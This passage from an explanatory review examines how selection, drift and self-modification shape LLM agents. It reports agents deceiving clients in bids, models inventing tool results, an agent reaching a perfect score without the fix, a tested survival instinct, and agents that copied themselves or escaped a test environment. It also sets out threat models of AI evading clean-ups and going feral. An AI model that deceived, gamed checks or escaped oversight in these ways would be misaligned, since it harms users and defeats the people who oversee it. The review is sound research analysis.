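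Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell slightly with GPT-4o and showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Selection may have contributed to the difference between Claude and GPT-4o, because survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out in six generations of the best Claude run but only two of the best GPT-4o run. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, which is consistent with a mutation bias.

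There was no neutral control to separate the two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest a different test, putting new agents into an unchanging population and comparing their strategies. A control would also be harder to interpret here than in the arithmetic markets, because these agents knew the rules and that the best half would survive, so they could design a strategy for the game even without selection.

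Chance in the first generation may have mattered too. Cooperation grew in three of the five Claude runs, where the first agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average. It failed in the two that started at 44% and 47%. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but if one exists, chance could easily put a small population on either side of it.

Other studies select among strategies that a language model has written in advance. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) describes fixed sets of 25 strategies, each converted into a short program, for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies a Moran process to strategies from newer models. At each step of this process, one agent is copied and the copy replaces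 another agent. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. A bias towards cooperation persisted in populations of 12 agents.

If the strategies stay fixed during the competition, no mutation bias can build up, although any bias of the language model would already be present in the strategies it wrote. Fixed strategies also make the effect of chance easy to calculate without a control run. If payoffs made no difference, a type that held four of the 12 places would take over the population in a third of runs.

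*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) happens to include something close to a neutral comparison. The agents had assigned strategies and copied those of agents that earned more. Two strategies always earned the same amount, and their shares of the population rose and fell without either winning, as one would expect from chance.

### Deception and persuasion

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, selected messages instead of agents. Two language models, each with eight billion weights, wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between the two messages in each pair. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained each model to predict what the audience thought of each message.

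Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases (five kinds of content for each of two models). The exception was disinformation in one model's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6%. Some of the increases were small in absolute terms. For the other model, the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose by 57%, but this was a rise from 0.91% to 1.43%, or about five more pitches across the 1,024 products in the test set.

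The same case gives reason to doubt that selection caused the increase in misrepresentation. The audience preferred the trained model's pitches to the original model's between 50% and 50.1% of the time, so the model had learned almost nothing about selling. If selection for persuasive pitches had increased misrepresentation, the pitches should also have become more persuasive. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing may change its behaviour even without selection. El and Zou compared their trained models only with the untrained ones. The equivalent of a neutral control would be a model trained on a randomly chosen message from each pair.

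In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios, and a client that could not check their claims picked the winner. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. In the condition called "neutral", agents received no advice to be honest or dishonest, but this condition isn't a neutral control because they still saw whether they had won.

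Each agent rewrote its instructions only once, and nobody removed the losers or copied the winners. Even when their instructions didn't mention deception, the agents already told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before the rewrite, and in 90% to 98% after it. Their share of deceptive turns and their win rate changed more. GPT-5's share of deceptive turns went from 64% to 78%, and its win rate from 6% to 48%.

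Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, a rare alternative can't displace it. Testing this would require adding a few honest agents to a population of deceivers and running many rounds of copying. Their own results also complicate the claim, because agents instructed to favour honesty did well too. Gemini won every contract in that condition, although its bids still contained falsehoods.

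### Behaviour that came with the model

Some behaviour that looks evolved can arise without evolution. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that every model tested in a simulated world tried to survive, although nobody had given it that goal. The paper attributes this to training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival.

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from simulated worlds in which agents received no instructions on how to behave. Attacks made up 9% to 14% of actions when agents had to compete to stay alive, but disappeared when every agent survived and only some could reproduce. The study links this to sexual selection in animals, but attributes all the behaviour to what the model learned before the simulation. Training can prepare an agent to respond to new conditions at once, so the difference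 between the two worlds is not evidence of selection. Comparing the first and last generations in each world would be more informative.

### Language models that copy themselves

In all the experiments above, something outside the agent copies it. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) instead describes very small language models that reproduce themselves. The genome is the text of a program. When the program runs, it trains a new model to output the same text, and any errors in that output are mutations that the next generation inherits.

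There was no separate population without selection, but some genomes carried extra content that had no effect on selection, which allows a comparison within the same lineage. One genome included a table for controlling a simple agent that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Hintze selected only for success at this task, and the table was perfect after 107 steps. A mutation in the copying code doubled the cost of each copy for some of the models, and it persisted because cost didn't affect selection.

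Another genome carried 100 facts that had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, mutations had changed 26 of them, and the model could answer 84 of the 100 questions about them. A third genome carried a short story, which lost its title, many of its letters and about 40% of its length. The lost length is less clearly due to drift, because selection in that lineage favoured copying that used fewer resources. Since a shorter story takes fewer resources to copy, selection may have favoured the two deletions that removed most of the lost text.

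An earlier version of the experiment followed the same logic as the token market, with a more drastic result. Hintze chose parents from a population of 100, favouring models whose training had used fewer resources, without checking whether they could reproduce. Eventually a mutation destroyed the settings that controlled one model's training, so it barely trained at all. Because it used so few resources, it was chosen as the parent in 99 of the 100 draws in generation 17. None of its offspring could copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation.

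## Do agents that retrain or rewrite themselves keep their safe behaviour?

Many agents that developers call "self-evolving" have no population and no random mutation. A single agent does a task, gets feedback and changes itself before the next task. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parts that can change into four groups: the language model's weights, the agent's memory, its tools, and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

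Some evolutionary reasoning still applies. The updated agent inherits most of its earlier self and keeps the updates that seem to have worked. This is a kind of selection, although it acts on updates within one agent rather than on a population of agents. Chen and colleagues argue that always preferring successful updates could make an agent move away from safe behaviour if the measure of success leaves out safety. An agent may also propose some kinds of update more often than others, which is similar to mutation bias. An update chosen for its effect on one trait can also change another, as in a correlated response.

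The formulas for genetic drift describe how chance affects which of N agents leave copies, so they don't apply to a single agent that updates itself. Any update it keeps takes over at once, because no other agent has the old version. Chance affects the agent through what it happens to experience. Suppose the six-legged robot kept notes on its best walks and consulted them before every step. If it had only ever walked on flat ground, following any of the notes would keep it walking, even when it reached a ledge.

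### Retraining on self-made tasks

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested all four kinds of change and called the harmful results "misevolution". They presented the work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

The main example of changing an agent's weights was Absolute-Zero, in which one model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. A computer runs the code to check each answer, and reinforcement learning rewards correct solutions and tasks of a useful difficulty. The table compares four models before and after this training. The safety figures are the share of safe responses to 400 harmful requests and, for the two coding models, the refusal rate on 160 requests for malicious programs.

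| Model (billions of weights) | Maths problems solved (%) | Safe responses (%) | Malicious programs refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (7) | 64.8 to 74.4 | 64.0 to 59.5 | not tested |
| General (14) | 66.2 to 76.2 | 64.8 to 57.0 | not tested |
| Coding (7) | 54.0 to 72.6 | 70.5 to 63.5 | 31.3 to 0.6 |
| Coding (14) | 54.8 to 78.6 | 66.5 to 60.8 | 32.5 to 5.0 |

Shao and colleagues also trained the two smaller models for 200 steps in their own runs, testing the models' safety every 10 steps. The smoothed safety scores declined gradually during training.

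Counting two further safety tests, safety fell in all 14 comparisons across the four models, so chance differences in what the models practised are a poor explanation for the decline. But random damage could also produce a consistent decline, because most random changes to a working behaviour make it worse. The study doesn't include the best control, which would repeat the training with the rewards shuffled among the answers.

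The paper also includes two other checks. The first found nothing harmful in the self-made tasks, so the smaller coding model hadn't learned from bad examples. The second used the correct solutions from its training for ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the original model. This reduced safe responses from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-training. Because copying the same solutions did more damage, the harm didn't come from the model inventing its own tasks. The most likely explanation is the forgetting already familiar from fine-tuned networks. The reward accurately measured problem-solving, which did improve, but it did nothing to preserve refusals.

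A second example, SEAgent, learns to use a computer by practising tasks of increasing difficulty. On 140 test cases, the share in which it completed something unsafe rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Some of that increase may be due to greater skill, since completing a harmful task takes competence and the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks in one program rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. However, the agent also tried to do unsafe things more often in most categories, and it began to carry out harmful instructions that it had previously refused.

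### Remembering what worked

An agent can change its behaviour without changing any weights if it saves notes on past tasks and reads them before new ones. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, three rounds of practice on 50 software problems. Its success rate on them rose from 46% to 60%. They then gave it the 160 requests for malicious programs, with its notes in the prompt. It refused 54.4% of them, down from 99.4% without the notes. The share that it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the notes, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter or so.

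This can't be forgetting in the usual sense, because the agent's weights did not change and deleting its notes would restore the original agent. The fall is far too large to come from chance in a test of 160 requests. However, all the notes came from one course of practice, and another might have had a smaller effect.

However, the drop might be due to an extra instruction or the longer prompt, not the contents of the notes. The original prompt told the agent only that it was a helpful coding assistant. The later one also told it to learn from earlier successes, then added pages of notes. The wording clearly matters, because telling the agent to treat its notes as references and not as rules raised refusals to 66.9%.

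Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents collected notes from harmless web tasks and retrieved the three most relevant ones for each new task. To control for length, the researchers also tested agents with equally long extra instructions in place of the notes. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks that each agent carried out.

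| Model | No notes | With notes | With filler of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion weights) | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion weights) | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The filler made little difference, so length wasn't the cause. Retrieving more notes also made the agents less safe. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to an "execution bias" in notes on harmless tasks, which describe how to get things done but not when to stop. When agents also faced harmful tasks and saved notes on their refusals, they behaved more safely but began to refuse harmless requests. The content of the notes therefore shifted behaviour in a particular direction, much as a mutation bias does.

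The case studies also show that some agents seemed safe at first partly because they couldn't complete their tasks. In some of the cases that turned unsafe, the notes had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so that it could finish a task it had previously failed. This explained 39% of Claude's failures in a simulated household, but none of the larger Qwen model's web failures.

Shao and colleagues also tested agents whose notes recorded a misleading measure of success. They wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history contained three successes and three failures, and showed a bad shortcut earning good ratings. In one, reassuring patients had scored better than sending them to hospital. Seven models then answered a new request. In one of the three runs, a judging model found GPT-5's response unsafe in 14 of the 40 cases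 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 39. Without the histories, none of the models gave an unsafe response. The misleading ratings explain this result, but because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the test doesn't measure how often agents would gather such experiences themselves.

The researchers therefore ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. It behaved acceptably until about round 60, then its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it refunded a customer who had no good reason to ask and received a high rating. After that, it associated refunds with high ratings. Chance probably determined when the first undeserved refund happened, and the misleading ratings made such refunds a habit. But this is a very small test, and the simulated customers may not be realistic. The researchers published instructions for only one rating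 agent, which rated a drone seller and was told to give a high score only if the seller lied about the drone.

In the same study, when a tool didn't work, GPT-4.1 invented a result in 60% of cases without memory and 70% with it, and Qwen3-Coder did so in 63% and 73%. With 30 cases, each increase amounts to only three more invented results, so chance could explain this finding more easily than the previous one.

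### Tools and workflows

An agent that writes a small program for one task can save it as a tool and use it again. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks, in which the first task was harmless and the second needed more care. For example, the agent might first write a tool to unpack an archive, then receive an archive designed to write files outside the chosen folder. The judge found unsafe behaviour in 56% to 76% of the second tasks, depending on the model, averaging 65.5%. The saved tool itself was faulty in 24% to 48%, and in the rest the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly.

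This shows that an agent can pass a fault on to its later self, but not that its behaviour got worse. A proper comparison would have the agent write new code for the second task, and that code might be just as insecure.

In another test, researchers hid malicious code in public software projects that the agents had to turn into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the 371 samples, but 69% when the prompt also asked it to check for safety. The agents had not changed between the two tests, so the results reflect their vigilance rather than any effect of evolution.

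The workflow experiment does include selection. An algorithm called AFlow tried changes to the steps a coding agent follows, over 20 iterations, and the researchers kept the version that scored best on ordinary programming problems. This process raised accuracy on one set of these problems from 81.6% to 93.3%, but refusals of the requests for malicious programs fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

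In the selected workflow, the model makes three separate attempts at the problem, then picks one. The researchers found that the last step of this harmless-looking workflow could favour a more detailed solution even when it was more dangerous. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the last step always chose a program when there was one, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts were refusals. The chance of that is 0.363³, or 4.8%, close to the 5.6% observed. The match may be partly luck, because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again.

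The weights hadn't changed, so forgetting can't explain the fall in refusals. It is better described as a correlated response, because choosing among several attempts improves coding and also makes refusals rarer. Testing the same three-attempt workflow without any search would show whether the workflow's structure alone is responsible.

Shao and colleagues compared the effects of workflow and memory changes using a single model, and concluded that workflow changes did more harm. Successful attacks did rise more with the new workflow (28.7 percentage points, compared with 21.9 for memory), but refusals fell more with memory (34.4 points, compared with 30.7). The model also refused 46.3% of requests at the start of the memory experiment and only 36.3% at the start of the workflow experiment, so the details of the set-up can shift the refusal rate by ten points before anything evolves.

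### Agents that edit their own code

In the early 2000s, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing and uses a population of agents.

The system starts with one coding agent, made of ordinary program code around a language model whose weights stay fixed. In each round, the algorithm picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes one new feature and edits its own code to add it. The resulting agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to become parents,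 but every agent in the archive has some chance.

The archive never removes a working agent, so chance can't eliminate a useful variant as it can in an ordinary genetic algorithm. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so an algorithm that kept only the current best would have lost that line. The mutation operator also evolves, because the agent that makes each edit is a product of earlier edits.

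After 80 rounds with a 2024 version of Claude, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set and from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search. The gain was nearly a third smaller on the full set, probably because the algorithm had favoured an agent that was lucky or specialised on those 50 tasks.

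Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions, and both did worse. One always used the original agent as the editor, so editing skill couldn't improve. The other had no archive and always edited the newest agent that could still edit code, whatever its score. This second version is close to a neutral control, so its worse performance indicates that the gains didn't come simply from a language model's tendency to improve code. But it lacked both the archive and selection by score, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

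The improvements carried over to another language model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The improvements transferred less evenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, up from the original agent's 14.2%, but the one evolved on Polyglot only reached 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%.

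The researchers monitored the agents and their code changes and found no sign of harmful behaviour. In a separate run meant to fix a different fault, one agent earned a perfect score without fixing it. The researchers also warn that if the benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make the agents less safe with each generation. One evolved feature was making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best, which resembles the workflow that made refusals rarer in AFlow. Testing refusals before and after the 80 rounds would show whether this feature also made them rarer here.

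The Darwin Gödel Machine uses fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Later systems have changed how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on clades, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems such as Hyperagents also let the agent edit the procedure that produces the modifications. That could improve the search, but the system could also evolve to become less able to change, as the Avida programs did when they stopped mutating.

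### Models that train on their own output

All the agents above have a way to measure success, even if it is a poor one. Model collapse, the gradual decline of models that train on text or images generated by earlier models, can happen without such a measure. Rare cases tend to disappear first.

A bell curve is enough to show how it works. Start with a curve whose variance is σ², and draw n numbers from it. Fit a new curve to them by calculating their average and their variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. Then draw n numbers from the new curve and repeat. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true centre, because their average has moved towards them by chance. The average has a variance of σ²/n, and the fitted curve is too narrow by that amount:

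expected new variance = σ² − σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n)

After t rounds, the expected variance is σ²(1 − 1/n)^t. With n = 100 numbers per round, it falls by 1% each round, and about 37% remains after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366). With n = 10,000, 99% would remain. The same formula gives the loss of diversity under random copying.

The centre also drifts. After 100 rounds with n = 100, it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started, so the model is more uniform and centred in the wrong place. Rare values decline the most. At first, about 1 number in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the centre. With 37% of the variance left, only about 1 in 1.4 million would lie more than three of the original standard deviations away, even if the centre had not moved.

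The variance shrinks for two reasons: biased fitting and chance. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would remove the bias, and the average variance across many repeats of the experiment would then stay at its original value. But chance would still shrink the variance in a typical repeat to about 36% of its original value after 100 rounds, while in a few repeats it would grow a great deal and keep the average up. With both causes, a typical repeat keeps only about 13%, and the average is 37% because some repeats keep much more. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) similarly treats collapse as a random walk of the model's parameters, and finds that biased estimates speed it up.

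Words can disappear completely. A word that makes up 0.5% of a text has a 61% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 words. If it is absent, a model that learned only by counting the words in that sample would never produce it again. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls the end of this process, when the model always produces the same token, "total collapse", and population geneticists would call it fixation.

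Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known demonstration of model collapse in 2024. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) explains that each of their models trained on data from earlier models, and that the models lost information about the real data over successive rounds. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) reports that experiments using only synthetic data had produced collapse in language models and two other kinds of model, and cites a proof that collapse is unavoidable in that setting.

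*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) pointed out in reply that new data usually add to the old data rather than replace them. In its mathematical model, errors kept growing when each round's data replaced the previous round's, but soon levelled off when the original and synthetic data accumulated.

The bell curve behaves the same way. If every round adds 100 new numbers to the pile and refits the curve to the whole pile, the new numbers make up half the pile in the second round, a third in the next, and so on. Their random errors therefore shift the centre less and less. The total variance of those shifts is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. The curve's expected variance therefore stays above 98% of the original after any number of rounds, whereas it falls to 37% after 100 rounds if the new numbers replace the old ones.

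Part of this benefit comes from having more data, since the accumulated data holds 10,000 numbers after 100 rounds. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which errors still levelled off when training used only a sample of the accumulated data. But it also cites a result that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulation only delays collapse.

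The dispute is partly about what "collapse" means. If it means errors that grow without limit, a model whose errors level off has avoided it, but that model may still be worse than one trained only on real data. As of 2026, there is good evidence that replacing all the original data causes collapse and that keeping them at least slows it. Researchers do not yet know how much synthetic data they can use in the long run without harming a model.

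Absolute-Zero is close to the risky end of this range because it trains on tasks it invents and uses no outside data. Running the code filters out wrong answers, a check the bell curve lacks. But it can't restore anything the invented tasks never include, such as harmful requests the model should refuse.

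## Could AI systems in use evolve away from what their makers intend?

Absolute-Zero, AFlow and the Darwin Gödel Machine all ran in experiments. Outside the laboratory, companies release new versions of their models, users alter them, and the popular versions spread. Although nobody runs this process as an evolutionary algorithm, a few biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have debated since 2023 whether it amounts to evolution and whether it favours systems that work against their users.

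### Competition as selection

The dispute began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applies Lewontin's three conditions to the AI industry. There are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. Hendrycks concludes that natural selection will act on AI, and he expects it to produce selfish systems because it has mostly produced selfish creatures in nature. Animals also evolve to help relatives, or others who can return the favour, but he doubts that either relationship will exist between people and machines that outperform them at everything.

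In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside call any trait "selfish" if it expands the influence of AI to people's detriment. By this definition, a system that helps engineers build a cleverer but less understandable successor has behaved selfishly, even if it has no wishes. Competition between companies and between countries favours such traits. A firm that lets AI make its decisions may beat one that waits for human approval, and its rivals then have to follow or lose business. Hendrycks (2024) says in his lecture slides that some misalignment, or behaviour contrary to what people intend, is inevitable under natural selection.

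Hendrycks's claim is different from the better-known argument, called instrumental convergence, that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. That argument could be true of a single system with no ancestors. An agent that resists being switched off is therefore evidence for Hendrycks's claim only if agents that resist also leave more copies than agents that don't.

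The weak step in his argument is from selection to selfishness. Lewontin's conditions imply that a population will change, but the direction of that change depends on which traits lead to more copies.

### Dogs, aircraft and potatoes

Boudry and Friederich dispute that step in *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*. They argue that Hendrycks starts with a broad meaning of natural selection, which includes a farmer choosing which animals to breed, but draws his conclusions from a narrower one, in which nobody chooses. Dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient, partly because people killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding.

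Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. They class today's AI as domesticated because people decide which models to build and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models. They don't claim that domestication makes AI safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill, much as people have bred dogs to fight.

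Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers and regulators demand it, and the costs of the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than either, because it has so many uses and its designers don't understand its inner workings. But they point out that plant breeders didn't understand genetics either, and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

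The potato example adds little support to their case. The breeders fully controlled reproduction and still got poisonous potatoes, just as Karl Sims did with his virtual creatures and still got towers that fell over. Controlling reproduction prevents selection for surviving in the wild, but it doesn't stop people from selecting for the wrong thing, which is the failure behind most of the documented cases.

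Biologists also disagree about whether human control defines domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, write that domestic species arose from more varied relationships with people than a definition based on control allows, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. Boudry and Friederich can still use control of reproduction as their test, but the history of domestic animals may not be a good guide to what such control achieves.

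Their point about heredity is stronger. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats evolution as a matter of degree. Populations fit Darwin's model best when offspring inherit from a few parents and differ from them only slightly. AI developers, however, borrow ideas from rivals and redesign large parts of a system at once. This weakens selection, because a population changes only to the extent that offspring inherit their parents' advantages. If a successor keeps only a tenth of its predecessor's unusual traits, selection on those traits has a tenth of the effect it would have if the successor kept them all.

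### Breeding for intelligence

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller and colleagues also distinguish breeding from evolution without a breeder, but they doubt that breeding will keep AI under control. Farmers selected animals for traits such as milk and fur, which don't help an animal escape, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it escape. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns in the press release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that this selection will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people.

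This argument depends on a correlated response. If the ability to escape increases along with intelligence, selecting for intelligence will increase both, even if nobody selects for escape. Boudry rejects the connection in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of his 2026 PNAS commentary *Domesticated, not feral*. He points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

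But a chess program can only choose moves, so it would seem controllable however strong it became. Agents that write code and use the internet are a better test. Shao and colleagues found that training models to solve more coding problems also made them refuse fewer malicious requests. This partly supports Müller and colleagues, because selecting for a skill weakened a safeguard. However, the models had become more willing to do what people asked, so the result doesn't show them becoming more independent.

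Müller and colleagues also expect imperfect controls to select for systems that evade them, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one self-copying agent in 1,000 has an inherited ability to hide. A clean-up deletes 99% of ordinary agents but only 90% of the ones that hide, and the survivors of both types then copy themselves at the same rate. Each clean-up therefore increases the ratio of hiders to ordinary agents tenfold. After three clean-ups, half the agents are hiders, and after four, 91% are.

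Boudry accepts this reasoning and thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. He acknowledges an exception, the large animals that early humans drove to extinction, but replies that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. This competition only helps if the domesticated AI is reliable, which is one of the things Müller and colleagues doubt.

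The two sides also interpret foresight differently. AI systems can pass on what they learn and improve by design rather than through chance mutations. Müller and colleagues find this alarming because it makes evolution faster, while Boudry and Friederich say it makes the process less Darwinian. Both can be right, because foresight speeds up change and directs it towards the designer's aim. If the designer is itself an AI system, we can't work out that aim from the theory of natural selection.

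The PNAS article's subtitle warns of "a new major transition in evolution", a term from a 1995 book by Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes such transitions as changes in the units of evolution. In the origin of animals, for example, cells that had reproduced separately became parts of a body that reproduces as a whole. By that definition, a transition involving AI would require something like a team of agents that is copied, and succeeds or fails, as one unit, so AI replacing people would not be enough.

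### What a breeder cannot see

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even careful breeding can go wrong because testers can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says animal breeders worked the same way for thousands of years.

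People make far more identical copies of an AI system than of any farm animal, so a rare fault that a developer overlooks reaches every user. A dog breeder who overlooks one may have a single dangerous puppy. If an AI system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At a million uses a day, that would mean 300 failures a day.

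Deception makes testing even harder. Müller and colleagues say that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate human writing. A moth with deceptive wing markings leaves more offspring if the markings work, but in his view, whether a deployed model fools anyone has no effect on its future copies.

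Developers decide what to release partly on the basis of tests, so a version that behaves better under test than in use has a better chance of release, whether or not it intends to deceive. Eicher's simulated models had no intentions, and selection still kept harmful beliefs that looked good on the test. Boudry and Friederich fairly object to the more dramatic version of the argument, in which a model hides its selfishness to survive selection. Such a model must already be selfish, so selection can't be the original source of its selfishness. For a Darwinian explanation, they say, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers responding effectively.

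### Danger without selfishness

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao published *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* in *Philosophy of Science* in 2026. Pilgrim and colleagues list them among the writers who warn that AI may evolve out of control, so Ramsey and Tao disagree with Hendrycks about where the danger comes from, not whether it exists.

The position in their title has good independent support. The agents in the token market evolved to give cheap, useless answers without pursuing any interest of their own. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the animals it infects. Even Boudry says a virus can do a lot of damage without wanting to.

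If this is right, much of the argument about selfish AI does not settle whether evolved agents will do harm. People could breed harmful machines even if Boudry and Friederich are correct that breeding won't produce power-hungry ones. Evidence of harm from evolved agents also would not show that they had acquired an instinct for survival.

### Who does the copying in 2026

"Breeding" combines human control over selection with human control over reproduction, but people can have one without the other. *Real-World Robot Evolution* classifies systems of evolving robots by whether people help with each. A similar division works for AI.

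| | People judge the behaviour | Nobody judges the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| People make the copies | A company tests a model, then releases it | An operator reuses whichever prompt earns most, without checking why |
| Software makes the copies | The Darwin Gödel Machine, scored on benchmarks that people chose | Tierra's programs, or an agent that spreads between computers by itself |

The major companies' models belong in the top left. They vary a lot, and success clearly affects what companies build next, but heredity is loose because engineers can change so much between versions.

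Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, come much closer to heredity. Users copy the weights themselves, then fine-tune them or merge them with others. Müller and colleagues say that so many independent selectors look more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry answers that thousands of separate farmers also bred medieval crops, and that breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce one dangerous type. But different tastes prevent convergence only on traits that people disagree about. Most users want low costs, for instance, so selection for low cost could push many separate lineages in the same direction.

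Users can also undo a developer's choices later. Suppose a version that ignores some safety rules is 80% as likely as a safer one to pass the developer's tests, but users copy it 1.5 times as often. It leaves 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as many copies as the safer version, so its share would grow from 1% to half in about 25 rounds. If users copied it only 1.2 times as often, it would leave 0.96 times as many and slowly disappear. Boudry would call the users bad breeders rather than blind selection, and he has a point, but the original developer has lost control under either description.

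Prompts and agent set-ups are the easiest things to copy. Pilgrim and colleagues modelled their market on operators who try several prompts, drop those that do badly and copy the rest. Darwin called a similar process "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by keeping the animals they like best without planning to change it. Unconscious selection seems to best describe the top right of the table, and it is a more immediate concern than feral AI because it doesn't require an AI to escape.

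Agents can now make many of these changes themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. They propose checking five things: whether a system can create new copies, whether changes persist in them, what produces the changes, what selects among them, and whether the system can reach outside resources such as cloud computers. As they describe it, Continual Harness changes itself and retains those changes, but it is still a single agent and not yet a population.

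*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a paper from August 2026, reports that the major laboratories are investing heavily in agents that improve themselves, but that most self-improvement loops soon plateau. This counts against runaway growth in ability, but is less reassuring about drift, because behaviour that nobody measures can keep changing after measured performance levels off.

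The two sides disagree most about timing in the bottom right. Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues accept that this behaviour isn't a result of evolution, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay took this as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. It was a serious loss of control, but evolution would also require the agents to leave altered copies, and some of those copies to spread more than others.

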